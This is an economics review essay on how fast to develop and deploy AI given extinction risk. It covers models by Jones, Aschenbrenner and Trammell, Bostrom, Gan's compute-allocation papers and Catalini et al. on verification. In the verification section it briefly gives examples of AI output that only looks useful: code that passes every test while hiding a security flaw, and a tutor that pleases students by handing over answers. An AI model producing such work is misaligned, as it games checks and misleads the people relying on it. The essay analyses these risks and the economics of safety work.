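*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version 2024) asks how long people should use an AI system that makes them much richer but might kill everyone. It assumes that each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. People should then continue until the value of a year of life, which starts at six years of consumption, reaches ten, the ratio of 10 percent to 1 percent.

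With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With θ = 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 1.57.

| | Consumption when people stop | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| θ = 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
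| θ = 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year, people should never use the AI for any of these values of θ, because the ratio of growth to risk is only 5 and a year of life is already worth six years of consumption. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the results show how sensitive the decision is to the assumptions and should not be taken as advice on how long to use the AI.

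People with different incomes or attitudes to risk would also make different choices. Jones told Gilson (2024), in *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poor countries may also accept more risk, because they gain more from an extra dollar.

### Why longer lives change the answer

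In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people face an ordinary death rate of 1 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for three possible rewards.

| | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
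|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| θ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| θ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With θ = 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because utility has a ceiling that doesn't apply to extra years of life. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and the ordinary death rate reduces the value of later years by another 1 percent. A constant yearly utility is therefore worth 1/0.02 = 50 times one year's utility. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 times. Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, people would accept up to a 25 percent risk of extinction for the longer lives alone.

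This result depends on the AI halving the death rate. It also depends on treating a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, which Jones notes many would reject. Both of his AI models leave out safety research, and he says it may be best to delay using AI until people can lower the risk.

### When standing still is dangerous

In Jones's AI models, people who don't use the AI face no risk of extinction. By contrast, *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) models a world that is already dangerous. Inventors can improve either ordinary technology or safety technology. The risk of extinction rises with total consumption and falls with the effort people put into safety. Because safety technology lasts, today's safety research also protects people later.

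Under moderate assumptions, the yearly risk first rises and then falls. People acquire the means to destroy themselves before they are rich enough to spend much on safety, and Aschenbrenner calls this period a "time of perils". Faster growth raises the risk in each year of this period but also shortens it, which improves humanity's chances overall. However, if the risk increases strongly with the size of the economy and new discoveries quickly become harder to make, catastrophe may be unavoidable. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points out that in Jones's fuller 2016 model, growth is not itself dangerous and only competes with safety for researchers.

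*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) begins with a simple model in which the hazard, the probability of catastrophe per year, depends only on the level of technology. The total risk then depends on how long people stay at each level. Suppose that technology must double to get through a stage with a hazard of 1 percent a year. At 2 percent growth this takes about 35 years, and the chance of catastrophe is 29 percent. At 4 percent growth it takes about 17 years, and the chance is 16 percent. If progress stops halfway, the hazard stays at 1 percent a year, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 63 percent after one century and 95 percent after three.

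This simple model gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safer, and if it isn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. The hazard is proportional to

*A*^α × *k*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology, which sets the most people could consume, and *k* is the share of that amount they keep. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, suppose technology becomes four times as advanced. If people keep half of what they could consume, the hazard is unchanged and they consume twice as much as before. If they keep about 35 percent, they consume 41 percent more than before and halve the hazard.

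People can become both richer and safer in this model because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. If α were greater, people would have to consume less and less just to keep the hazard constant. The planner also protects the future more carefully when expecting it to be richer.

The argument for faster growth applies only when all technologies speed up together, so it doesn't support speeding up AI models while safety methods develop at their old pace. It also requires safety policy to respond to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policy tightens on a fixed timetable, and faster progress turns an avoidable catastrophe into a certain one.

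### Risk from the act of discovery

Some dangers come from developing a technology, for example when a company builds an AI system whose immediate effects nobody can predict. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this hazard as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Faster progress also shortens each stage, so if policy doesn't change and the risk is small, doubling the speed multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1).

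If ζ is 1, as in Jones's papers, the speed of progress has no direct effect on the total risk, although stopping would avoid any risk from discoveries not yet made. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, because running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed lowers the total risk by 29 percent. Slowing AI development would therefore make people safer if most of the danger comes from rushed or simultaneous experiments. It would help less, or even do harm, if most of the danger comes from living with risky technology that already exists.

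Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude, in the December 2025 version of their paper (updated January 2026), that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may be high. Faster growth improves both consumption and the chance of survival until it reaches that rate, beyond which greater safety again requires slower growth.

### Waiting to learn about the risk

Cutting the resources for AI research may delay progress by less than the size of the cut suggests. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the speed of AI progress as dependent on research resources, with total resources growing at a steady rate. The model's formula implies that halving the share of resources devoted to research delays any given level of capability by less than the time total resources take to double. If they double every year, the delay is less than a year.

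Such a delay could be valuable if people use it to learn how dangerous the technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) studied a technology that can raise productivity in every industry but can also cause a disaster. According to Quartz, they found that people should adopt it gradually to learn about the risks before many industries depend on it. Jones says they favor delay because the costs are partly irreversible.

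Joshua Gans (2025) found that if people learn about the harms of AI by using it, this generally favours faster adoption. According to Quartz, Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that adoption may itself provide knowledge that reduces the risk.

An invented example shows how the two assumptions lead to different conclusions. A new AI system would bring a benefit of 10 in its first year and, if it is safe, another 90 over all later years. It has a 1-in-5 chance of being dangerous, in which case it does damage in the first year and people then stop using it. The damage is 300 if nobody can reverse it, or 10 if people can undo most of it. The table shows the average result of each choice.

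| | Irreversible damage (300) | Mostly reversible damage (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | 22 | 80 |
| Wait a year and learn from research | 72 | 72 |
| Adopt in a tenth of the economy for a year | 67 | 72.8 |

If research can reveal an AI system's danger, it is best to wait when the damage would be irreversible and to adopt the system immediately when it would be reversible. If people can learn about the danger only by using the system, they learn nothing by waiting a year, so they should adopt it everywhere if the damage is reversible and run a limited trial if it isn't.

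A limited trial resembles the policy that Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, which combines a tax on the technology with rules that keep it out of high-risk industries at first. But a trial is useful only if using the system less also limits the damage. It would not protect against an AI system that could kill everyone from a single laboratory. Quartz also cites the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that a rival country might develop more dangerous AI while others wait.

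### The people who die during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers a different harm from waiting, the loss of lives that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could save. He argues that it could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and that 170,000 people die every day without it. He compares developing it to a risky operation for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease.

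In his simplest calculation, people alive today have 40 years left on average. Successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the probability of universal death is *p*, launching immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

so the launch is worthwhile at any risk below about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that ageing can be reversed. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

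The 97 percent threshold applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. If people can instead wait while safety research lowers the risk, the best delay in Bostrom's model is usually a few years at most. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for, since a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and nearly useless if it is very slow. Discounting future years by 3 percent also lengthens the best delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less. In many cases, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use.

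The number of lives lost to a short delay depends on the death rate during it. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate before superintelligence, which is 2.5 percent a year if people have 40 years left on average. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, another year of safety work then has to lower it by about 2 percentage points to save more lives than the delay loses. But the world's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the population. At that rate, a short delay loses considerably fewer lives than a constant rate of 2.5 percent implies, and lowering the risk by 0.6 points is enough to make up for a year's delay.

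In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. If future generations matter too, extinction is a much greater loss, while a delay harms them comparatively little. He notes that he concluded in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified on that view if they lowered the risk of extinction. In a preface to the paper's online post, he warns that choosing the best date overall would require considering important factors that he leaves out.

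## Safety research as computing power taken from customers or capability research

An AI laboratory can do more safety research without slowing its progress if it serves its customers less. The economist Li Gan compares this option with slowing down in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The paper models one laboratory that initially uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research, which makes its models stronger, and 5 percent for safety research. Any increase in the safety share has to come from one of the other two uses, and Gan asks which source removes more danger for a given loss of customer services.

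### The pace of research

The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. In between, capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 at a pace of

φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε.

Here *K* is the laboratory's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share it devotes to capability research. Stronger models speed up research, so φ(*F*) is ten times as high at the end as at the start. The exponent ε is 0.5, so doubling the speed of research takes four times the computing power.

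With the initial shares, which Gan calls full speed, the whole period lasts 18 months. The first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

Halving capability research's share of computing power to 25 percent slows that research by 29 percent at any given date and level of capability. The laboratory then finishes 4.1 months late, or 7.5 months late if its computing power does not grow.

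### Two kinds of hazard and a stock of safety knowledge

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard per month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*).

The first term, state hazard, is the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month. The second, step hazard, is the danger of developing a more capable one. Slower progress prolongs exposure to state hazard but leaves total step hazard unchanged, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case where ζ is 1.

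*S* is the laboratory's stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards for every later model. Each month it grows by

0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s*/5%)],

where *s* is the share of computing power for safety research. At 5 percent the bracket equals 1, and a month's work removes about 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the laboratory also learns from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only a fifth.

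The main risk figures are judgments that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the example, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent with strict outside safety assessments. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and works back to the 0.086. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes place in the last three months.

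### The limit on lost services and the deadline

In Gan's model, a regulator chooses the shares that make catastrophe least likely, subject to two limits. One limit caps the services that customers lose. Gan measures the monthly value of services as the square root of the product of AI model quality and the computing power that serves customers. Model quality rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, customers who lose 22 percent of their computing power lose only 11.5 percent of the value of their services.

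In the main results, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received at full speed over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months of average service. Under this limit, if the research share stays at 50 percent and the shares do not change over time, the laboratory can raise its safety share to 14.8 percent and leave customers 35.2 percent.

The other limit is a deadline. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would need about that long to catch up. The model regulates only one laboratory. It uses the fixed deadline to represent competitors, whose reactions could change the result. In the main cases the deadline has no effect, because the cap on lost services is stricter.

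### Taking from customers or from research

If the laboratory takes computing power for safety research from customers, they lose services immediately, but new models still arrive on time. If it takes the computing power from capability research instead, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models and for the machines that will be freed when capability research reaches its goal.

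Each percentage point of computing power taken from capability research delays the end by 0.11 months, or a little over three days, which also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. A point taken from capability research therefore removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

The table compares the two sources. Each column shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of computing power into safety, starting from the 14.8 percent share.

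| | From customers | From research, if customers can later use all the freed machines | From research, if they can use none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in cumulative hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Services lost (index units) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Reduction per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

In the middle column, customers receive 95 percent of computing power after the period ends, and the value of their services immediately jumps by 64 percent, so delaying that jump sacrifices a lot of value. In the last column, customers receive only 45 percent, and the jump is 13 percent.

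Taking computing power for safety research from customers is as good as taking it from capability research when the customer share after completion is 63.5 percent. It is better to take it from customers now if they will be able to use more than that later, and better to slow capability research if they will be able to use less. Anthropic's stock-market filing, which Gan cites, gives some support to both cases. The company describes its computing power as a single pool that it can move between uses, but also warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

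### How firm the 63.5 percent threshold is

The threshold depends on several assumptions that nobody has been able to check. The following table shows how the threshold changes when Gan varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Research starts with 65 percent of computing power | 97% |
| Research starts with 35 percent | 47% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power | 116% |
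| Customers may lose up to 34.5 percent of services | 107% |
| Value of services is a fourth root instead of a square root | 240% |
| Value of services is a power of 0.75 instead of 0.5 | 43% |
| The period lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 61% |

Above 95 percent, slowing capability research does less harm than taking computing power from customers, however many machines customers can use, because safety research keeps its 5 percent after completion. A larger cap on lost services also favours slowing capability research, because customers who have already given up a lot lose more from each further cut. In the model, slowing capability research does less harm in every case once the cap exceeds about 30 percent.

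The comparison depends most on the value of extra services. Gan cites estimates that when prices for AI output fall by 1 percent, customers soon buy slightly more than 1 percent more. If prices reflect what the last unit is worth to customers, extra services lose value much faster than under the square-root assumption. The threshold would then be so high that taking computing power from capability research always sacrifices less than taking it from customers. Customers may respond more strongly over time, but these short-run estimates are a reason to doubt that taking it from customers sacrifices less, even if customers can use all the freed machines.

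### Why early safety spending buys more

If the shares of computing power stay fixed, the laboratory can lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent within the 11.5 percent cap on lost services. Under the same cap, it can reach 51 percent by giving safety research a larger share early and a smaller one later. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all computing power and returns to 5 percent when capability is halfway to its final level. Capability research keeps its 50 percent throughout, so all the extra computing power for safety comes from the share that serves customers.

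| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | With fixed shares | With early safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% | 51% |
| 25% | 16% | 14% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

Letting the laboratory also slow research would lower the 51 percent by less than one more percentage point, even if customers could use none of the freed machines. These results assume that the danger ends when the laboratory reaches its goal. If the final model's state hazard continues afterwards and falls only as knowledge grows, the probability of catastrophe is almost 100 percent at full speed and about 99 percent with a safety share slightly below the 14.8 percent.

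Early spending is better because knowledge gained early protects against more of the hazard still to come, and because customers lose less when the laboratory takes computing power from them early. By the end of the 18 months, the laboratory has eight times as much computing power and its models are ten times as good, so the same share of its machines provides about nine times as much value to customers as at the start (√(8 × 10) ≈ 8.9).

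The lower cost of early spending seems to matter more than the longer protection it gives. "Early" here means roughly the first 15 months, after which, at full speed, three quarters of the hazard still lies ahead. Much of the cost advantage comes from Gan's assumption that learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety rather than the amount. A 5 percent share contains eight times as many machines at the end as at the start but adds no more knowledge per month. If the part of learning that uses computing power grew with the square root of the laboratory's total, growth in computing power would no longer favour early spending, though better models and the shrinking hazard ahead still would.

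Stronger models might also make safety research more productive. In Gan's model, this can reverse the advice only if the research's productivity more than triples over the period. The growth models of Jones and Aschenbrenner support the opposite advice because people in them care less about extra consumption as they get richer.

Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests the timing of a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. A pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later date does better. The best date stays the same if the productivity of safety research triples over the period. But if half of the early knowledge also no longer works on the final models, it is best to wait about nine months, which lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

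### Checking the 73 percent in Anthropic's accounts

According to Gan, if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of computing power, taking some of that share for safety research does less harm than taking it from customers, however many machines customers can use. Each percentage point taken from such a large share delays progress less, and customers with a small share lose more from each point taken. Gan argues that one company is probably above this threshold, because at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers.

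The company is Anthropic, whose filing for a stock-market listing became public on 26 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion for the half-year, according to the filing and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). The breakdown below comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which relies partly on its own estimates.

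| Use of computing power, first half of 2026 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | at most $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | 66% |

The 73 percent is therefore correct, but it covers more than capability research. It includes free use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, although free users receive a service just as paying customers do. Without free use, the figure could be as low as 66 percent, which still includes safety research and Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude. Gan cites an Anthropic estimate that safety took about 6 percent of research computing power in one week of 2026. Subtracting 6 percent of the 66 leaves about 62 percent, just below the 64 percent at which the answer changes.

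Gan accepts that the true share could be below 64 percent, but still concludes that the accounts point to slowing capability research. The accounts are too close to the threshold to settle the question. The shares also change quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that up to 44 percent of computing costs went to paying customers in the first half of 2025, and Gan cites estimates that OpenAI's research share fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025.

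### When safety work also advances capability

Some safety research also makes models more capable. Gan studies this spillover by assuming that each unit of computing power in safety research advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit in capability research. The regulator must fix the shares of computing power before knowing whether there is a spillover or how productive safety research is, and must keep lost services within the cap in every case. With the 11.5 percent cap and full use of the freed machines, the best choice is to keep research at 50 percent and raise safety to 14.5 percent.

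| What turns out to be true | Risk at full speed | Risk with the chosen shares | Extra risk from not knowing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| It is half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% | 0 |
| It is as productive as assumed | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| It is 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
| It is as productive as assumed and has a spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |

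With a spillover, the formula for the pace of research implies that the laboratory finishes about six days early. This slightly raises the risk, because safety knowledge has less time to build up. But customers receive better models and the freed machines sooner, which makes up for some of the services they lost. A regulator who knew about the spillover could therefore take more computing power from customers without exceeding the cap and lower the risk to about 53 percent.

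In these cases, by contrast, the regulator would choose the same shares however productive safety research is. If the research works poorly, those shares still reduce risk as much as the cap allows, but the remaining risk is very high.

In Gan's model, safety research increases customer services only through the spillover. But the spillover also makes the rules harder to enforce. The model assumes that a regulator can distinguish safety research from capability research, but a laboratory could describe work that mainly advances capability as safety research, and outsiders might find it hard to dispute that description.

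### A ceiling on risk and the productivity of safety research

A regulator could instead promise to keep the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether the regulator could keep this promise and still meet the 12-month limit on delay. The answer depends mainly on how productive safety research is.

The paper's ceiling on state hazard is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three leading companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final models' state hazard would be about 57 times that ceiling, so research would have to halve it almost six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

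The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, the laboratory cannot keep both promises. Even at 57 percent, it would have to spend all its computing power on safety for the full 30 months, leaving none for developing the models.

Gan therefore looks for a plan that works in practice. The laboratory devotes everything to safety research for 12 months. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed path using only 12.5 percent of its machines for capability research. If it devotes the rest to safety, it can keep both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

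| Lowest productivity the regulator has to allow for, compared with the assumed level | Can it promise both? | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes, after 12 months of safety research alone | 13% of services |
| 100% | Yes, after 7.5 months of safety research alone | 4.1% of services |

The 13 percent figure understates how drastic the plan is. Customers would receive nothing for 30 months, but the index gives most weight to later years, when computing power is far more plentiful. By the same measure, the 11.5 percent cap in the other paper reduces five-year services by less than 0.4 percent, so the promise of a ceiling reduces them about 35 times as much. In return, the plan leaves a risk of 8 percent at the lowest productivity for which it works, and 2 percent at the assumed productivity.

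Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would be very valuable to such a regulator. If it ruled out every level below the assumed one, rather than only those below 69 percent of it, the cost would fall by more than two thirds. But the plan also relies on early safety knowledge still working on much stronger models. If half of that knowledge stops working by the end, the plan needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

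Rules that fix the shares of computing power don't commit the regulator to a particular level of hazard, but the risk then varies with how productive safety research is. In one example, the regulator reserves so much computing power for customers and safety that capability research gets only 7.7 percent. If the laboratory learns nothing from safety research, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. With a ceiling on hazard enforced by slowing development, the length of the delay varies instead. It is 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

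### Services, revenue and reliability

Gan's index of services has no prices, so it doesn't show how much money a laboratory or its customers would lose, and the two losses could be very different. Suppose a laboratory cuts the services it sells by 22 percent and raises its prices until demand matches supply. If customers buy 1.1 percent more for every 1 percent fall in price, which is close to the short-run estimates, its revenue would fall by only about 2 percent. Customers would bear nearly all of the loss, because they would pay almost as much for fewer services. A single laboratory with close competitors would probably lose more revenue, since its customers could go elsewhere.

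Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that the quality of services depends only on the AI model's capability. It therefore leaves out the possibility that safety research makes AI output more reliable, as does Jones's model of spending on AI risk.

The 11.5 percent loss of services comes from cutting customers' share of computing power from 45 to 35.2 percent. A fairly modest improvement in quality would offset it: customers would lose nothing if the extra safety research also raised the quality of each unit of service by 28 percent throughout the period.

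## Verification and reliability as inputs to production

Safety work adds most to output where AI produces more than people can trust. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this will become normal as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do most human mental work. Computing power keeps making AI labour cheaper, but someone still has to verify the work, and few people have the experience to do so. Catalini and colleagues therefore regard verification as "a primary production technology" and not merely a compliance cost. They support this with a model that they have not estimated from data.

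### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

Tasks in the model differ in how hard they are to automate and in how soon mistakes come to light. In its simplified version,

cost of automating a task = *i*/*K*, and

cost of verifying it = *w* × *t*/*S*.

A higher *i* means a harder task, and *K* combines computing power with the knowledge and data available to the AI. The reviewer's wage is *w*, and *t* is the feedback delay, the time until the true result is known. This delay is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running and years for a venture capital investment. *S* is the reviewer's experience, which lets them judge the work without waiting. A long delay is expensive even if reading the work takes minutes, because someone has to be responsible for the result until it is known.

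For example, if a reviewer with an experience of 5 earns $100 an hour and checks a task with a feedback delay of 20 hours, verification costs $400. Doubling *K* halves the cost of automating the task but doesn't change the cost of verification. A reviewer with twice the experience would halve the verification cost at the same wage, but the wages of the best experts may rise faster than their skill. If wages rise with *S*^1.5, the more experienced reviewer earns $283 an hour and verification costs $566.

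Automation can also make verification more expensive by reducing people's experience. In the model, people gain experience from routine work and deliberate practice, and gradually lose it. If AI takes over half of the routine work and nobody practises in other ways, the stock of experience eventually halves, and verification costs twice as much at the same wage. Meanwhile, experts' corrections become training data, which makes further tasks cheaper to automate.

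A firm uses AI for a task if that costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to check the task if checking costs less than *B*, the most it is willing to pay. Suppose AI costs less than a worker for 60 percent of all tasks, checking costs less than *B* for 45 percent, and 40 percent meet both conditions. That 40 percent, the verifiable share, is two thirds of the tasks AI does. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between 60 and 45 percent the measurability gap. If AI improves until it can do 90 percent of tasks and people can still afford to check only 45 percent, the gap widens from 15 to 45 percentage points, and people can check at most half of the tasks AI does.

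Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since a user can judge the results in seconds. Very hard work can also be easy to check. For example, a mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how the AI found it.

### Checked work in production

In the production equations, AI labour counts only if people can verify it:

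*M* = *H* + *vL*.

*M* is total routine work, *H* is the part that people do themselves, *L* is the AI labour in use, and *v* is the share of that AI labour that people can verify. Output depends on *M*, on capital, and on the time and experience of the experts who steer and check the AI. If the other inputs stay the same, each additional unit of routine work adds less output than the one before.

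The rest of the AI labour causes a drain on the economy of

*X* = (1 − τ) × (1 − *v*) × *L*,

where τ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the AI's behaviour matches what people want. The drain is work that uses up resources and only looks useful. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of code that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw, and a tutoring system that keeps students satisfied by giving them the answers. The drain leaves less output for consumption and investment.

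In a hypothetical case, people do 50 units of routine work and a fixed group of experts can verify 50 units of AI labour. Output starts at 100 and rises with the cube root of *M*. A tenth of the unverified work is harmful (τ = 0.9). The table shows what happens when the firm doubles its AI labour, its verification capacity, or both.

| AI labour | AI labour that experts can verify | Output | Drain | Output minus drain |
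|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 100 | 100 | 114.5 | 0 | 114.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 114.5 | 10 | 104.5 |

Adding only AI labour leaves output unchanged and triples the drain. Doubling verification capacity gains 19.5 units with either amount of AI labour, 14.5 from extra usable output and 5 from avoided loss. A firm that bore the whole drain would not use AI labour it couldn't verify. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use it anyway, because much of the damage falls on others.

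If verification keeps pace with AI labour, so that experts always check half of it, doubling the AI labour raises net output from 95 to 104.5. Even then, more AI labour is harmful if too much of the unverified work goes wrong. At the starting point of the example, this happens when τ is below two thirds. (The formula in the paper would put the threshold at one half, because it leaves out an exponent from the paper's own production equation.)

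Much of the argument depends on the equations giving unverified work no value even when it is correct. In the example, nine tenths of the unverified work is what people wanted. If it counted towards *M*, doubling the AI labour without any more verification would raise net output from 108 to 118. Doubling verification capacity as well would then add only about 6 units instead of 19.5. Verification is therefore a severe bottleneck only where people can't use unverified work or where its failures are very expensive. A hospital can't use drug doses that are right only nine times out of ten, but a list of advertising ideas is useful even if one in ten is bad.

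Catalini and colleagues also assume that each unit of harmful work destroys exactly one unit of output. This simplifies the mathematics, but no measurement supports it. They take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. They warn of a "Hollow Economy" in which unverified work makes measured output boom, although such work adds nothing to output in their production equation.

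### Ten steps that must all succeed

Reliability matters most in long jobs, where one mistake can ruin the whole result. If a job has ten steps and each independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. The improvement raises the number of usable results by half, so a firm could devote a third of its resources to it and still have about as much usable output as before.

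Improving only one of the ten steps from 95 to 99 percent has a much smaller effect, raising the job's success rate from 60 to 62 percent. The same improvement adds almost 4 percentage points if the other nine steps are already at 99 percent.

A firm can get more usable results from an AI by adding checks. Suppose a job has ten steps and the AI succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time. If a perfect check follows each step and the AI gets a second attempt whenever it fails, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time and the whole job 97.5 percent, with 5 percent more work for the AI. If the firm checks only the finished job and repeats all of it after a failure, the success rate is 84 percent and the AI does 40 percent more work. Well-placed checks can therefore raise usable output as much as a more reliable model would, as long as they are cheap and the AI doesn't repeat the same mistake.

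### Weak links

Economists call this "weak-link" or "O-ring" production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) names quality control as another task whose failure can be very damaging, and adds that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model weak links as amounts of work, not as chances of success. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is below 1, the scarcest task limits output, however much of the others people produce. They use a value of 0.3.

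Their model has no separate task for verification, but we can use their formula to see what would happen if verification were a weak link. Suppose production consists of doing work and checking it, and both are equally important.

| Amount of work done | Amount of checking | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.67 |

Ten times as much work raises output by only 34 percent if the amount of checking stays the same. Doubling the checking would raise output by 25 percent before this increase in work, but would almost double it afterwards. Cheap AI labour would therefore make investment in verification much more valuable.

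The history of computers gives some support to the weak-links idea. A computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in US private business has fallen from about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3 percent. Jones and Tonetti conclude that extra computing power is a poor substitute for other things. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave, even infinite software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, because software is 2 percent of GDP. That figure fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. With the 0.3 they usually use, the gain would be 0.9 percent.

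Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87 percent of US productivity growth would have been lost if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any new tasks. If unreliability keeps AI out of many tasks, safety work that makes it reliable enough to do them could be worth far more than improving AI at tasks it already does. The estimate is rough because it relies on ChatGPT's research tool to judge which tasks machines had taken over, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

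Automation may eventually eliminate weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI development continues historical patterns. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, the last weak links disappear and income explodes around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts even earlier automation, with growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to their views on weak links. For verification, the disagreement is about whether AI can also do the checking.

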